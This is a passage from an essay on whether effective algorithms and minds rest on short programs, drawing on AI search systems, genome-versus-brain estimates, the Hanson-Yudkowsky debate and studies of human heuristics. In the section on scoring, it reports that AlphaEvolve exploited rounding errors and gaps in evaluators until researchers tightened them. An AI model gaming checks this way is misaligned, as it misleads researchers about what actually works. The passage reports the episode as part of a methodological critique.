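In Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, released in March 2026, an agent edits the script that trains a small language model, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts new text better. In about two days, an agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Here too, the changes transferred to a larger model, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Most were corrections and better settings for known methods, so they improved the training script without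 making it a new algorithm.

### Where the shortness comes from

A short program is weaker evidence that effective algorithms are generally short if the search was set up to prefer short programs. FunSearch favours shorter programs when selecting which versions to show the model. Karpathy's instructions tell the agent that simpler code is better and that a tiny improvement isn't worth many extra lines. In the work on Lion, people removed the statements that made no difference. The length of these programs therefore partly reflects the researchers' preferences, though this doesn't make the programs less useful.

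Random generation can also favor simple candidates without an explicit preference for them, as in Mingard and colleagues' experiment with random weights. Dingle and Hutter cite evidence of this bias in several systems, including genetic programming, which evolves code by random changes. A search may therefore return something simple partly because simple candidates turn up most often.

The programming language matters too, since one library call can replace hundreds of lines. AM's concepts were short in Lisp, and Eurisko needed a new language before small changes to heuristics were useful. Language models are trained on a large body of human code, so they tend to propose programs with familiar parts and a length people find convenient.

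The scoring method has the greatest influence on generality. Eurisko's crew of 101 did extremely well in its simulator but would be useless in a real navy. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited rounding errors and other gaps in their evaluators until they made the checks stricter. When the score covers only one size or one distribution of problems, a short program can score well by exploiting that case. A direct test would run the same search with and without its preference for short code, then compare the best programs on kinds of problems not used in either search.

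## Do evolved and human problem solvers use short methods?

The human genome is hundreds of thousands of times too small to list the connections in a human brain, so the inherited procedure for brain development and learning must be far shorter than such a list. But the genome still has room for a lot of specialised content, and researchers disagree about how much of human ability rests on a few general principles. In experiments, people often use simple strategies and do better when a task's hidden rules are easy to express, though what counts as simple depends on the language the experimenters chose for describing strategies and rules.

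### The genome and the brain

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) compares the genome's capacity with the information needed to list the brain's connections. The human genome has about three billion nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds and carries two bits, so the genome can hold about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying a connection's target neuron takes 37 bits, so a list of all $10^{14}$ connections would take $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the whole genome encoded the brain.

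The genome of the small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is large enough to hold a complete wiring table for its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect takes about 91,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million. The human genome is too small to hold such a table for human neurons, so it has to contain rules instead. Such rules can be very short. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

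The genome limits the length of what the brain inherits, but not of what it learns. Young rats, for example, are born with cells that come to respond to particular places, so they form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest. They have to learn the places, and do so again in each new environment. Similarly, AlphaZero's short training program doesn't limit the length of the network it produces.

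The human genome's six billion bits are short only compared with the brain. They could store about 1,000 long books, and are six million times the length of a thousand-bit universal searcher. The inherited procedure may be much shorter, because the genome also specifies the rest of the body. Genome size is also a poor guide to the procedure's length, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. The count also leaves out the egg cell, which reads the genome much as an interpreter reads a program.

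The limited room in a genome may favour short procedures, as Vendrov suggested, but some of those procedures are specific to one task rather than general methods. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of the other species still digs like its biological parents. Zador argues that an animal that is competent at birth usually outcompetes one that needs a month to learn, unless learning eventually leads to better performance.

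### Compressing networks through a small genome

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck, and suggests it may be useful because rules that have to fit into a small space may be more general, and so more likely to work in new situations. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this idea on artificial networks. They gave every neuron in a network a binary label and used a second, much smaller network as the genome. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them.

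They trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and used its output as the large network's new starting weights. They then repeated the cycle, 500 times in the case of handwritten digits. The table shows how accurately the large networks classified images straight from the genome, without further training:

| Task | Compression | Accuracy from the genome alone | Accuracy after full training |
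|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In a video game, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played nearly as well at the start as a fully trained one.

The evidence that compression produces more general rules is mixed. Starting weights compressed from the digit task slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred weights from a photograph task to a house-number task, a fully compressed network learned as quickly as an uncompressed one, although it transferred 92 times fewer parameters. Compression did better when they transferred only the first layer, and the network reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8.

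Without compression, a simulated animal trained to run often learned odd solutions, such as sliding along upside down. With a genome only 4.9 times smaller than the network, it ran normally and adapted much faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50 per cent. In this case, a shorter description did lead to a more general method.

In the photograph task, the compressed networks began with an advantage but afterwards learned no faster than other networks. Unlike evolution, the procedure uses gradient descent and copies what a network has learned back into its genome. Some of the compression would also have been possible without any general wiring rule, because large networks contain a lot of redundancy. Shuvaev and colleagues note that standard pruning can remove 90 per cent of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy.

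### A few principles or a lot of content?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how much of intelligence consists of general methods. They argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008 and on stage in June 2011, according to the overview *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They mainly debated whether an AI system could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought this was plausible because a few insights into how thinking works could improve a mind at almost everything. Hanson thought ability depends mostly on a large stock of specific knowledge, which takes a long time to build up.

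In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson lists the evidence on the other side. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Humans came to dominate their close relatives, chimpanzees, which can't work as scientists in human society. The invention of science led to progress in many unrelated fields. People also make many specific reasoning errors, which suggests that a better design is possible.

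Hanson replies that the correlation between test scores has other explanations. People with different talents may tend to have children together, some abilities may help with others, or brains may differ in some general chemical resource. He sees little reason to think that people with high IQs have a feature of brain design that others lack. This reply seems right, since a faster processor speeds up every program on a computer, whether it runs one or a thousand. On errors in reasoning, he answers that any mind has to give up some accuracy to save time and resources.

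The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to dismiss. Zador makes a related point about mice. The basic organisation of the neocortex was in place about 100 million years ago, while modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old, and there is no evidence that human brains use any fundamentally new principle. Language and reasoning may therefore have been a fairly small addition. The visual and auditory cortex also have similar wiring, which suggests a circuit that can learn many things. But evolution had already been shaping the brain for hundreds of millions of years before that addition, so a great deal of the brain's content could still be inherited.

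Culture is another possible explanation for human success. Once people could pass on what they had learned, knowledge could accumulate over generations without any change in the brain. This would explain why people with much the same brains lived by foraging for most of their history and now build computers. It also makes human success weaker evidence that each person's brain uses a powerful general method.

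Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees who live among people don't learn to do science. Some inherited difference must matter, but we can't tell from human achievements alone whether it is a general ability to reason or a narrower talent for learning from others.

The two men also disagreed about Cyc, Lenat's attempt after Eurisko to build an intelligent system by entering a vast number of facts by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, identifies Yudkowsky as the sceptic and lists this among the disagreements that are fairly easy to judge. Systems that learn from text have since done far better than Cyc, which supports Yudkowsky's doubts about entering knowledge by hand. But these systems need enormous amounts of text and billions of weights, which is closer to Hanson's view of what ability requires.

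### Can evolution reach good short programs?

Even if good short programs exist, evolution can find them only if small changes lead from one to another. *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions* (Ma and Hermundstad, 2024; preprint 2022) examines this for a task that researchers have given to flies, rodents, monkeys and people. An animal repeatedly chooses between two ports that sometimes give a reward. One port is better, but which one changes from time to time without warning.

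Each program has up to five internal states. A state specifies which port to try, which state to enter after a reward, and which to enter after no reward. The simplest sensible program, known as win-stay, lose-go, has two states. It tries the same port again after a reward and switches ports after no reward. A five-state program takes at most about 28 bits to write down, five for the ports and 23 for the ten transitions.

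Ma and Hermundstad evaluated every distinct program of this size, and counted as good those that did at least as well as win-stay, lose-go:

| Largest number of states | Distinct programs | Good programs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 129 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 5,108 | 108 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 268,536 | 4,230 | 1.6% |

Ideal play, which requires tracking the exact probability that each port is the better one, earns a reward on 31.6 per cent of tries, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. The best two-state program reaches 27.8 per cent and the best five-state program 30.4 per cent. The five-state program therefore achieves about 80 per cent of the possible gain over chance. Only 58 of the good programs were simplified versions of the ideal calculation, so a theorist starting from the ideal would have missed most of the effective short methods.

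Nearly all the good programs were linked by single mutations, each of which changes one state's port or redirects one transition. A five-state program has at most 45 such mutations, and if the good programs were scattered at random, fewer than one of these on average would lead to another good program. To link the remaining good programs, Ma and Hermundstad had to include 262 weaker ones. An evolutionary search found 50 to 70 per cent of the good programs after exploring 5 to 11 per cent of the space.

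The hidden parity had no such path. But this evolutionary search had advantages over natural evolution, because it tried every mutation of each program it selected and kept rejected programs for later use. Ma and Hermundstad also chose settings in which ideal play was much better than win-stay, lose-go, because otherwise there would have been few programs in between. The study covers one task and very small programs, written in a notation where a small change usually still makes sense. Lenat found how important such a notation is when he moved from mathematical concepts to heuristics.

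### Human strategies as programs

In simple tasks of this kind, people and animals often depart from the standard theory, in which a learner gradually adjusts an estimate of each option's value. Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024), in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that they use short programs. Their model builds strategies from a list of basic operations such as adding, comparing and choosing the largest number. It then looks for strategies with a high value of

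$$\beta V + \log p$$

where $V$ is the expected reward, $p$ is the strategy's probability under a prior that favours short programs, and $\beta$ sets how much reward matters. If $\beta$ is 100, each extra bit of program has to raise the expected reward by about 0.007 to be worthwhile.

For 20 choices between two options with fixed chances of reward, the model found a series of increasingly long and effective programs. One of the shortest was win-stay, lose-shift (also called win-stay, lose-go). A longer one kept a running total of the evidence for each option. A program of intermediate length counted rewards, ignored failures and chose partly at random. Correa and colleagues compare this program to rodents that seemed to learn only from rewards in earlier studies.

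They also used the model to explain an earlier experiment, in which people chose more randomly when they had six choices left than when they had only one. The model's program adds up the rewards from each option and multiplies the totals by a constant. The larger the results, the more consistently it picks the better option. With six choices left, the program can use a smaller constant because the totals grow and make later choices more consistent. A smaller constant takes fewer bits to describe, since the prior halves the probability of each successive whole number.

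That explanation depends on how many bits it takes to write each number in a language the researchers designed. Writing 10 in that language takes nine more bits than writing 1, but in binary notation 10 is only three digits longer. If large constants took fewer bits, the predicted difference between one choice and six might be smaller.

The language also affected the form of win-stay, lose-shift. A person would probably write it with an "if", but the model's version doesn't use one. It starts with the pair of numbers (0, 1), replaces the number for the last option with the last reward, and picks the option with the larger number, or the first option if the numbers are equal. This works, but it is short only because of how the language breaks ties. Nothing in the behaviour of people who follow the strategy suggests that they represent it this way.

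### When ignoring information is best

Some well-known human heuristics ignore most of the available information. Suppose someone is choosing between two flats using ten features. A careful method weights every feature, which takes 80 bits if each weight has eight. Equal weighting counts the advantages on each side, and recording whether each feature is good or bad takes ten bits. One-reason decision-making uses only the most important feature that differs, and naming that feature takes fewer than four bits.

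Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2021), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, asked where such heuristics come from. Nobody builds the heuristics into their model. It learns from many decisions in one kind of environment how to make later ones, while limiting its use of computational resources. What it learned depended on what it already knew:

- When it knew how the features ranked in importance, it used only the top one.
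- When it knew only that each feature counted in an option's favour, it weighted them equally.
- When it knew neither, it learned a separate weight for each feature.

In three experiments, the vast majority of participants used a heuristic when the model predicted they would. This helps explain why earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether people use heuristics, since they gave participants different kinds of information.

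These short methods can also be accurate. Binz and colleagues cite a comparison on 20 real-world problems in which a one-reason rule did as well on average as logistic regression, a statistical method that fits a weight to each feature. Simple rules have an advantage when data are scarce. But each heuristic suits a particular environment, so a solver that works in many environments also needs a way to choose among heuristics. In Binz and colleagues' model, the solver acquires this through a long process of learning.

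### Are easily expressed rules easier to find?

Zhao, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Laws in Innovation by Recombination*, tested whether people are better at finding rules with shorter descriptions. They recruited 120 people online for a game about combining crystals of different shapes and textures. Successful combinations produced crystals worth ten times as many points. Each player had 40 actions, which they could spend on combining crystals or cashing them in, and played under one of three hidden rules:

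| Ease of expression | Which crystals combine | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|
| High | Those with the same shape | 48 |
| Medium | Circles with squares and triangles with diamonds, if the textures differ | 48 |
| Low | The same pairs of shapes, if the first texture is not earlier than the second in a fixed order | 46 |

Players scored the most points under the easiest rule and the fewest under the hardest, even though random combining would have succeeded about equally often under each. The rule accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of scores.

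Afterwards, the players wrote advice for a future player. Players with the medium rule wrote the longest descriptions, although Zhao and colleagues had expected longer descriptions for rules that were harder to express. One likely reason is that many players with the hardest rule hadn't found it and had little to report.

Zhao and colleagues measured how far each rule could be compressed by counting symbols in their own notation, which has a symbol for "same". Without that symbol, the easiest rule would have to list all four shapes. The choice is reasonable because people have a word for "same", but it means the experiment can't separate short rules from familiar ones. The hardest rule also depends on an arbitrary order of textures (solid, dotted, lined, checkered). Players might have found a rule of the same length much easier if the order had been visible, for example from light to dark.
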